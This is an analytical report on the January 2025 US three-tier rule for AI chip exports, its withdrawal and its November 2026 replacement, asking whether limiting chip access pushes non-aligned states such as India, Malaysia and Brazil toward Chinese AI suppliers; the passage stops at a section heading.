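# Whether tiered chip access pushes non-aligned states toward Chinese AI

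## The AI stack and the three-tier chip rule of January 2025

In January 2025 the United States published a regulation that sorted countries into three levels of trust and set how many advanced AI chips each could buy. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to train or run AI models. The tier rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, let eighteen close allies and partners buy almost freely, continued to bar sales to countries under a US arms embargo, and capped sales to nearly all others. The next administration withdrew it that May, two days before exporters had to comply. The US government has continued to decide who gets the best chips, through licences and negotiated deals.

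The dispute over the rule's middle tier continued after the rule ended. Many countries in that tier are non-aligned, meaning that they belong to neither the American alliance system nor a Chinese bloc and deal with both sides. India, Malaysia, Brazil and most African states are examples. Critics of the rule held that governments the United States ranked as less trusted would turn to Chinese AI. Its defenders thought that China had few chips to sell, and that conditional access would tie these countries more closely to American suppliers. Others think both camps overrate chip policy, because Chinese models are cheap and free to download and Chinese firms often built the local networks years ago. These views are hard to judge without first defining "Chinese AI", since AI is several products that a country can buy separately.

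### The layers of the stack

The AI stack is the industry's term for the full set of products needed to run AI. Chips are at the bottom. Above them are the data centres that house thousands of chips, and the cloud services through which customers rent time on those chips. Next come the models, and then the applications, such as a chatbot for a tax office or a program that reads X-rays. Compute is the processing capacity available for training and running models, whether a country owns the chips or rents them. The boundaries between layers are loose. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a law firm's note, counts five components in the "full-stack" package that the US government began promoting abroad in October 2025.

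American firms are strongest near the bottom of the stack. In January 2025 they were by far the dominant exporters of AI hardware and dominated the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Nvidia leads in chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft lead in cloud services. Among Chinese firms, Huawei makes Ascend AI chips, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent sell cloud services. The competition in models is closer, and American and Chinese developers distribute them differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell online access to closed models and keep the weights, the trained parameters, to themselves. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them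 on their own hardware. Applications come from firms all over the world, including local ones.

The technology allows a country to buy different parts of the AI stack from different powers. A ministry can run DeepSeek's model on Nvidia chips in a locally owned data centre. Malaysia was already mixing suppliers on a large scale when the tier rule appeared. Nvidia had a $4.3 billion partnership with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL to build supercomputing facilities, while ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was on course to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian data centre capacity by 2027. Both figures come from *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

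A country that adopts Chinese models may still be buying as many American chips as before. The tier rule's limits applied almost entirely to chips. Anyone who claims that the rule drove a country toward China therefore has to identify which layer of the AI stack changed and explain how a shortage in one layer led to a switch in another.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The tier rule grew out of controls aimed at China. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, announced restrictions on China's ability to buy and make advanced chips, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023). BIS targeted four areas where America and its allies had a clear lead: chips, the machines that make them, parts for those machines, and design software. But China could still buy chips that fell outside the original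 thresholds and trained models almost as well as the best ones, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explains that BIS stopped using the speed of a chip's connections as a criterion and added "performance density", which is roughly processing power per unit of chip area. The 2023 update also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 jurisdictions, according to Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*. These included every country under a US arms embargo and others through which restricted chips might be diverted. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) adds that the requirement covered any company with its headquarters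 or ultimate parent in an embargoed country, wherever the company operated.

Some non-aligned states thus needed American permission more than a year before the tier rule. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia mattered most because both wanted a lot of compute and had close ties with China. Washington granted some licences to the Emirates after months of talks. To get Nvidia chips, the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The American government used its control over chips to change what a customer bought in other layers of the AI stack. India, Malaysia and Brazil were outside the 2023 licence groups, so the tier rule would have been their first real limit.

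### The terms of the rule

The tier rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement and then made exceptions. "Tier" is commentators' shorthand. The regulatory text, available in an unofficial copy from an archive of AI laws as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), uses two lists. The favourable list, Tier 1, consists of the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these places could receive chips there under a standing exception, with some paperwork. The unfavourable list, Tier 3, consists of BIS's existing register of arms-embargoed countries, plus Macau. Applications to ship chips to these destinations faced a presumption of denial, as they had before. Tier 2 is everywhere else.

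A company's headquarters mattered as much as where it operated. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur got Tier 3 treatment, and a Brazilian company's data centre in Frankfurt did not get Tier 1 treatment.

Tier 2 covered every country left out of the other two tiers, which made it an odd mix. CSIS notes that it grouped India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland with Yemen. It also included 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland and the Baltic states. The rule had no separate category for non-aligned states, so any theory that Tier 2 status pushes countries toward China has to account for Poland as well as India.

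BIS capped the total chip performance each Tier 2 country could receive from 2025 to 2027 at 790 million TPP (total processing performance), about 50,000 H100s. It would presume in favour of licence applications up to the cap and refuse any beyond it. A country that used up its allocation in the first year would have had to wait until after 2027 for more. The cap could double if the country's government signed an agreement with Washington on export controls, technology security and clean energy.

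Any buyer in a Tier 2 country could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without counting toward the cap. According to the White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research bodies. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate owner of the chips, so two unrelated Brazilian universities would each have had the full allowance.

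Large data centres had a different way round the cap. A validated end user is an operator that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips on security conditions, and the tier rule created two versions of the status for data centres:

- A universal validated end user had to come from a Tier 1 country or the United States. One approval let it build almost anywhere outside Tier 3, but it could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
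- A national validated end user could come from any country outside Tier 3, and needed a separate approval for each country in which it built. Its allowance rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027.

Chips that went to either kind of operator did not count against the host country's cap, as BIS confirmed in its questions and answers on the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

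The status was hard to get. Applicants had to meet the US government's strictest standard for civilian cloud security, vet their staff, and have either patrolling guards or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response. The server core could have no windows. National applicants also had to hand over a list of customers. One passage of the regulation requires an agreement between a national applicant's government and Washington, but another only allows officials to seek one. All applicants had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from Chinese firms or those of any other Tier 3 country. The rule thus offered other companies the kind of bargain G42 had made. Removing Chinese suppliers was probably the hardest requirement for a telecoms company that had used Huawei equipment for years.

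The rule restricted models less than chips. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, a threshold no existing model met at the time, and BIS would presumptively refuse licences for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. American and other Tier 1 companies could still keep such weights in their own secure facilities in Tier 2 countries. Open weights were exempt, as was any closed model less capable than the best open one. The rule also didn't restrict sending requests to closed models over the internet, the usual way to use them, so a company in Nairobi or São Paulo could have kept using the best American models without owning a chip.

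### Why officials sorted countries this way

Officials wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and close allies, and to have everyone else use American technology. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, stated both aims in the announcement, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The White House fact sheet described a world whose AI "runs on American rails". Officials restricted access because they feared what advanced models might do in hostile hands. The rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance as dangers.

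This explains the barred class, but officials said they restricted countries such as Malaysia and Portugal because of leakage. BIS believed that some Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and that others were renting compute abroad. It chose the Tier 1 countries because their governments had measures against diversion and their technology sectors would use advanced AI to serve interests they shared with the United States. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's guide that quotes this passage of the preamble, infers that Tier 2 countries all lacked comparable controls on chips and compute.

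Officials also had an administrative motive. The G42 negotiation had taken months, and they did not think they could repeat it country by country. They hoped fixed quotas and advance approvals would be quicker.

The stated test considers both a country's export controls and its alignment with American foreign policy interests. A non-aligned state can pass and enforce an export control law more easily than it can adopt those interests. If alignment decided a country's placement, non-alignment itself counted against it. The regulatory text does not explain the placement of individual countries, so outsiders have had to guess. CSIS offers two plausible guesses, attributing India's placement to its legacy of non-alignment despite warming ties, and that of Southeast Asian countries to the risk of diversion.

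### The cap in numbers

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800. (At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations, each half as long, so the product is the same.) The cap then works out as

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips.

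CSIS gets 49,901 from a slightly more exact rating, and puts the cost at roughly $1.25 billion.

Newer chips use up the allocation faster. The 790,000,000 TPP covers about 22,000 Nvidia B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, or about 13,000 GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each. Dividing the rule's other allowances by the TPP per chip gives the following rounded figures.

| Allowance | TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300s |
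|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 | 13,000 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 | 26,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 141,000 | 84,000 |

A country at its cap would have had the same computing power whichever chip it bought, since 13,000 GB300s have the same total TPP as 50,000 H100s. CSIS describes the caps as shrinking, which is true of the number of chips. Computing power would have shrunk only relative to the leading companies' clusters, which grow as chips improve. CSIS cites an estimate that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, and on that trend a fixed quota loses well over half its relative value in three years. This was partly deliberate, as BIS set the allowances for national validated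 end users about twelve months, or one chip generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

### When a cap binds

A cap binds when it stops somebody from buying what they would otherwise have bought. Under the tier rule this depended on demand outside the exceptions. The cap would bind if

total demand − small orders − chips for validated end users > country cap.

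Total demand here means demand for controlled chips from 2025 on. As Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes, it excludes chips delivered earlier and chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20.

Suppose a country wants the equivalent of 120,000 H100s by the end of 2027. If American cloud companies with universal approval install 60,000, a local operator with national approval installs 20,000, and universities and smaller firms buy 10,000 through small orders, the remaining 30,000 chips fall under the cap of 50,000. If local companies without approval instead want to own all 120,000, in large orders, the country is 70,000 chips short, or 20,000 short if its government has signed an agreement. The shortage depends on who owns the chips and whether Washington has vetted those owners, since total demand is the same in both cases. A government that wanted compute under its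 own control would therefore have reached the cap long before one content to rent from Microsoft.

The Carnegie Endowment expected few countries to reach the country cap, because few have both the ambition and the means to build major AI data centres. CSIS replied that this understated the harm to Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates. Malaysia is its strongest example. Data centre capacity there was expected to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that suited to the newest Nvidia chips. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a full country cap of 50,000 needs only about 70 megawatts. The cap was tiny compared with Malaysia's plans, so its effect there would have depended almost entirely on how much of the new capacity belonged to validated operators. CSIS acknowledged this, saying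 the damage would fall mainly on capacity that American cloud giants were not going to use. Those companies also faced a limit, and CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably break the 7% rule.

Carnegie seems right about most countries and CSIS about a handful. A cap of this size does not limit countries where no domestic company is planning a billion-dollar order of chips.

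### Placement and dates

The rule tightened access to advanced chips for some non-aligned states and loosened it for others. India, Malaysia, Brazil and 46 of the 54 African members of the United Nations were in Tier 2. The other eight African members were in Tier 3: the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe. The rule changed little for these eight, because American controls on advanced chips already covered them. It tightened the terms for India, Malaysia and Brazil, which had not needed licences before. It loosened them for parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where buyers who had needed a licence for any advanced chip would have gained the small-order exception and a quota with a presumption of approval.

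BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, and it formally took effect that day. It was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, on 15 January. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and validated end users had until 15 January 2026 to meet the toughest security requirements. On 13 May 2025 the new administration announced the rule's withdrawal in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The administration told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, promised a formal repeal and a replacement, and complained that the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". No exporter had to turn away an order because a country had reached its cap. If the rule moved anyone toward Chinese suppliers, it did so because governments and companies expected restrictions or felt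 insulted by the ranking during the four months when the rule looked likely to apply.

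## Chip access after the tier rule was withdrawn

The withdrawal notice of 13 May 2025 was only a press release. The tier rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, but BIS did not apply it, and buyers in India, Malaysia and Brazil could get American chips about as freely as in 2024. In November 2026 BIS repealed the rule and, in the same document, imposed new licence requirements on Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries.

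### Withdrawal without repeal

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whether a press release could withdraw the tier rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decided on 12 May, concluded that the press release was itself a rule subject to the Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security had never submitted it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the tier rule therefore remained legally in effect, and exporters should keep checking their sales against it because the government has five years to bring a case. The risk was probably small, since a prosecutor would have had to punish a company for relying on the government's own announcement.

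The gap mattered more for Chinese companies operating abroad. The 2023 controls had required a licence to sell them advanced chips anywhere in the world, but the tier rule rewrote those provisions, and after May 2025 it was unclear how much of the new text still applied. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that sales to Chinese subsidiaries outside China needed a licence. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, argued that BIS had partially suspended the controls by not enforcing the tier rule, and took the guidance as a sign that American firms had made illicit sales. Lawyers cited in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) thought the guidance was more a clarification than a new restriction. It let companies keep running chips they had already bought. If FDD is right, for a year the withdrawal made it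 easier for Chinese companies in places like Malaysia to buy American chips.

On the day it withdrew the rule, BIS also announced steps to strengthen chip controls, including a warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked violating American export controls. So the US government dropped its quotas on American chips while it tried to deter buyers from the main Chinese alternative.

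### Licences by negotiation

The 2023 licence requirements were the main country-based limits still in force. They covered the arms-embargoed countries and a wider group including Armenia, Azerbaijan and Bahrain, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The wider group also included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which got their chips through agreements negotiated at the highest political level.

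Besides being slow, this kind of bargaining makes access harder to predict. Under the tier rule, the quotas and the conditions for exceeding them were public, but a government negotiating its own deal can't be sure what the next government will be offered, or whether the terms will last. Only countries that needed licences had to negotiate, though. India didn't need them, so an Indian company with the money could order the chips.

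### The export programme and Pax Silica

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025 took the opposite approach to a quota, and told the Commerce Department to promote exports of the whole American AI stack. Groups of companies apply together, and each proposal has to name the countries it is aimed at and explain who will build, own and run the data centres. The full-stack package must contain:

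- chips and servers, with storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security measures for those models
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

The Commerce Department selects priority packages in consultation with other departments. These packages can then receive federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies. This support could matter more to a country short of capital than any chip quota, since the tier rule offered no help in paying for the chips it allowed.

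Packages sold under the programme still need a licence wherever export controls require one. The programme also sells the layers together, which suits a government that wants a single supplier but appeals less to one that wants American chips and a Chinese model.

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Its first signatories included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. Israel, Singapore, Qatar, the Emirates and India had all been in Tier 2, so the group's members come from more than one of the old tiers.

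Unlike Tier 1 status, Pax Silica membership carries no right to buy chips. The Emirates still needed licences after joining, and Singapore, a founding member, was one of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026.

### The draft rules of 2026

BIS's first attempt at the promised replacement for the tier rule was a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". It sent the rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) in Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that tracks regulations. The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan as a partial repeal of the tier rule followed by a "more streamlined framework" for exports. But the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called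 for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. An official told Bloomberg that discussions of the draft had been preliminary.

By August the plan was narrower. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a "cut-down" version of the tier rule that the administration might show to industry in September. It would target Chinese companies' use of servers in other countries.

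This became BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. It is an interim final rule, so it applies at once and the public can comment afterwards, until 19 January 2027.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule repeals nearly all of the tier rule. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter by Gayed (2026), reports that the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps and the validated end user scheme for data centres are gone. The new rule also removes the control on closed model weights and formally restores the older licence requirements, which cover the embargoed countries and the wider 2023 group. BIS still claims the power to control chips made abroad with American technology,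 wherever they are going, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). A Brazilian buyer therefore can't avoid the licence by having Nvidia's chips shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan.

BIS then added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list of destinations that require a licence. It cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up in China. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, connects the rule's timing to a scandal over Megaspeed, a company that reportedly arranged $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

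Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the licence requirement in all five countries, provided that the exporter files reports. According to Gayed, these reports are monthly and began on 1 December. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips without a licence, but a Malaysian or Japanese company needs one. The tier rule would have let a Japanese operator apply for the same blanket approval as an American one. The new rule favours American cloud companies more than the tier rule did, since it also removes the 7% limit on the share of their computing power they could place in any one Tier 2 country.

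The new rule is harsher for small local buyers in the five countries. The tier rule would have let a university in São Paulo import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. BIS has now removed that exception, so the university needs a licence to import even ten. Buyers in India, Poland and most of Africa are much better off, and now face neither a cap nor a licence requirement.

Companies in the five countries will also find it harder to have their own advanced chips made abroad. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless the designer can show otherwise, and BIS has left designers in licence-requiring countries fewer ways to do so.

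#### Renting compute to Chinese companies

The rule's other main control applies to data centres everywhere, including those in Tier 1 countries. Anyone supplying chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will judge applications case by case. Until November, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could legally rent one abroad, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

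The threshold is low. Dividing by the TPP per chip gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or 200 GB300s. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is roughly one megawatt, and ByteDance alone was on course to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because BIS adds up the compute of data centres that are linked. It does exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for TikTok's users, so ByteDance may be able to keep some of its capacity. Training a chatbot on the same chips would not qualify.

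Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of their earlier arrangements "contestable". BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system on governments that tolerate evasion.

This control limits whom companies can serve with American chips, which gives some companies in non-aligned states a new reason to consider Chinese hardware. An operator in Johor whose best customers are Chinese may have to choose between them and American chips if it can't get a licence. The tier rule would instead have limited how many chips the operator could buy.

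### What China itself can buy

While BIS was working out how to stop chips reaching China through other countries, the president was letting Nvidia sell more chips directly to China. In April 2025 the administration began to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market, which halted sales. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

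BIS codified the new policy in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. It now reviews license applications case by case for chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which it previously presumed it would refuse. The H200 qualifies, with the same 15,800 TPP as the H100 and faster memory, but the B200 does not because it has about 36,000 TPP.

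The conditions in the Federal Register text protect American customers first. Exporters must show that sales to China will not take factory capacity from chips for the United States, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the exporter ships to American customers. Buyers must also screen their users to prevent unauthorised remote access. Under the 50% limit, if Nvidia ships 100,000 H200s to American customers, it may ship up to 50,000 to China, which is as much computing power as the tier rule would have allowed a whole Tier 2 country over three years. Actual sales also depend on Beijing, which discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 in 2025.

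These sales weaken one reason for sorting other countries into tiers. It makes less sense to restrict H200s in Brazil for fear that they will leak to China when a Chinese company can apply to buy them directly. That reason still holds for the newer chips that China can't get, which are the ones most large data centres want.

### Closed models

The American government does not ration ordinary use of closed models by country, and even the tier rule would not have restricted their use over the internet.

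American developers also set their own limits. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies whose majority owners are in China or another country it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. Both developers sell to customers in India, Malaysia and Brazil, so a company in one of these countries that chose a Chinese model in 2025 or 2026 did not do so because Washington had blocked access to American ones.

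### Terms by type of buyer

The table shows the rules on chip access as of early December 2026. Every row except the last covers companies with no parent company from China or another embargoed country. The control on serving Chinese customers applies in every row.

| Buyer | Advanced American chips | Main conditions | Closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in a Tier 1 country, such as Germany or Japan | Any, without a licence | None specific to the country | Available |
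| Former Tier 2, no country licence: India, Poland, most of Africa | Any, without a licence | None specific to the country; the cap is gone | Generally available |
| Former Tier 2, newly listed: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Only with a licence | American-owned companies exempt if the exporter reports | Available |
| Former Tier 2, older licence group: Saudi Arabia, the Emirates | Only with a licence | Terms often negotiated between governments | Available |
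| Company in China | H200 class, with a licence | Case-by-case review, a volume limit and user screening under the January 2026 rule | Not offered by OpenAI or Anthropic |

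## The argument that exclusion sends states to Chinese suppliers

According to this argument, countries want AI enough to buy it from somebody, so if Washington rations American chips, they will buy Chinese ones. The United States would then lose both the sale and its say over how those buyers use the technology. American technology companies pressed this case hardest, starting before BIS had published the tier rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of Oracle, which sells cloud services, predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024) that the draft would cede most of the world's advanced AI installations to China. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (January 2025), he added that the rule would shrink American firms' global chip market by 80%.

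That figure is hard to believe. Glueck shows no calculation for it, and the rule did not restrict sales within the United States and put few limits on the eighteen Tier 1 partners. Microsoft, for example, expected to spend more than half of that year's $80 billion AI infrastructure budget in the United States.

Microsoft's objection was more careful. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that customers in Tier 2 countries had begun to doubt they could buy enough computing capacity in future, and would look elsewhere. He warned that the rule, if left unchanged, would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". Smith wanted to drop the caps but keep the security standards for data centres.

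NVIDIA's statement of January 2025 argued mainly that the rule would make American companies less competitive, and it named no Chinese supplier. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, put it more bluntly in May, telling reporters that the United States should spread its AI as fast as it can, "Because if we don't, the competition will come" (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, applied the argument to the Gulf states, which had needed licences since 2023. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) quotes him as saying that such limits would "push them into the arms of China".

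Nvidia designs the restricted chips, and Microsoft and Oracle rent them out. All three would probably have opposed a quota whether or not it helped China, so their opposition is weak evidence that it would have done so. Their positions on the security standards also match their business interests. Microsoft wanted to keep the standards, which it could meet more easily than a small foreign rival could. Oracle, whose plans for Malaysia would probably have broken the 7% rule, objected to the standards as well as the quota. But sellers hear from worried customers first, so Smith's account of those worries is some evidence, even though it names no customer.

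People outside the chip industry reached similar conclusions. In Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), John Villasenor expected the rule to push about 150 countries to build supply chains without the United States and form closer technology ties with China. In CSIS's *Export Controls*, William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, likened Sacks's case to the old debate over encryption software, when supporters of exports said it was better for countries determined to buy encryption to buy it from America. He thought exporting was the right policy for AI chips in general but not for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, because chips sold there might well end up in Russia or China.

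In its strongest version, the argument is that Chinese products only have to be "good enough" and arrive early, because customers will find it expensive to leave later. *How we win* (Glueck, 2026) comes closest to stating this version. The argument doesn't require Chinese chips to match Nvidia's, or countries to give up American technology altogether. Exclusion could give Chinese suppliers this early start in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

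### Unmet demand

A company that wants 50,000 chips but may import only 20,000 could order the other 30,000 from Huawei. This is called backfill, which happens when a rival supplier replaces goods that an export control blocks.

Villasenor expected the 25% and 7% limits to make each approved American cloud company concentrate on three large markets, so that even favoured markets such as India and Brazil would run short and most other countries would get very little. But the Brookings article leaves out the small-order exception and the chips that countries could import under their own caps. Glueck considered an exception for small quantities and called it "essentially a null set". The final rule allowed each buyer 1,700 H100s a year, which is a lot of computing for a university but very little for Oracle. At CSIS's price of about $25,000 a chip, they would cost more than $40 million.

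Even a real shortage would not send all the unmet demand to China. A Brazilian bank that can't buy chips, for example, can rent them from Microsoft. Chinese suppliers would fill the gap only if they had chips to spare and the buyer insisted on owning the hardware. If this happens, Chinese chip sales to the companies Washington refused should rise soon after the refusal, by an amount related to the shortfall. Sales to countries far below their caps should not change. The tier rule can't provide this evidence because it was withdrawn before any country reached its cap.

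The Gulf offers better evidence, because buyers there faced licensing for longer. The Council on Foreign Relations described the chip deals of 2025 as a real-time test of whether restrictions had been driving such countries to China. The record before those deals gives Sacks's argument little support, since G42 gave up its Huawei equipment to get American chips. But G42 had a realistic hope of a licence, and a flat refusal might have pushed it toward Chinese suppliers.

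The licence requirements of November 2026 are another test of this argument. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four newly listed Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have put loans on hold. These are signs of stalled projects rather than orders for Huawei, though two weeks is too short for an operator to change supplier.

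The rule has also reduced demand. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that Chinese companies are the dominant customers for rented compute in Southeast Asia. An operator that loses these customers may not need replacement chips of any make. If it tries to keep them by installing Chinese hardware, it will be competing for scarce chips. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that a chip shortage inside China is worsening, and that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

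### Doubt about future supply

Smith's argument was about operators' expectations of future supply. Operators plan data centres years ahead, and their engineers write software to suit particular chips. An operator that fears a quota in 2027 may therefore start testing Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, while it can still buy as many American chips as it wants.

This predicts a different pattern from backfill. Buyers should take on second suppliers even in countries well below the cap, mostly through small trial orders placed alongside American ones. The trials should also have continued after May 2025, because a company that saw Washington announce a quota and drop it four months later has little reason to trust the next policy. The sudden listing of five countries in November 2026 should have led to more trials.

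This seems the most plausible for companies of the mechanisms that could have operated during the rule's short life. But Smith's own post contains some evidence against it. The week before, he had joined the Polish prime minister in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres in Poland, a Tier 2 country. Microsoft evidently expected to get the chips and find customers for them. The rule also discouraged diversifying, since an operator that depended on advanced Chinese chips could not become a validated end user.

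CSIS worried more about a gradual move away from American control than a sudden switch, and described how it could happen without Chinese chips. The tier rule exempted open-weight models, so Tier 2 governments that disliked American control over their models had a reason to build on open ones, and Chinese developers contribute more of those than anyone else. The incentive was weak in early 2025 because the control on closed weights did not yet apply to any model. If CSIS is right, the start of the shift will not show up in chip sales.

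### Offence at the ranking

A government can resent its tier even if its companies have all the chips they want. The think tank ITIF (2025) objected that the rule pressed countries to choose between the United States and China and so risked alienating important partners. Smith reported that Poland's leaders were asking why Washington had put them in the second tier.

Offence at a low tier should show up in public complaints, reluctance to sign security agreements with Washington, less help against smuggling, or Chinese companies winning state contracts that American ones could have won. It should be strongest where a government had expected to rank higher. Poland had expected that, but a NATO member that feels slighted by Washington is unlikely to turn to Huawei. An Indian or Brazilian government has more freedom to do so, but perhaps expected less. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated bad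 placement as fixable and recommended keeping some version of the tiers while giving India, Israel and Poland better terms.

In an early response to the new listings, a Singapore government spokesperson defended the country's reputation and said that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Officials were also discussing the details with the American authorities. The government may well have been offended, but it responded by reassuring Washington. Singapore depends on its reputation among foreign companies more than most countries do, so Brazil or Indonesia could react differently.

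### Revenue and lock-in

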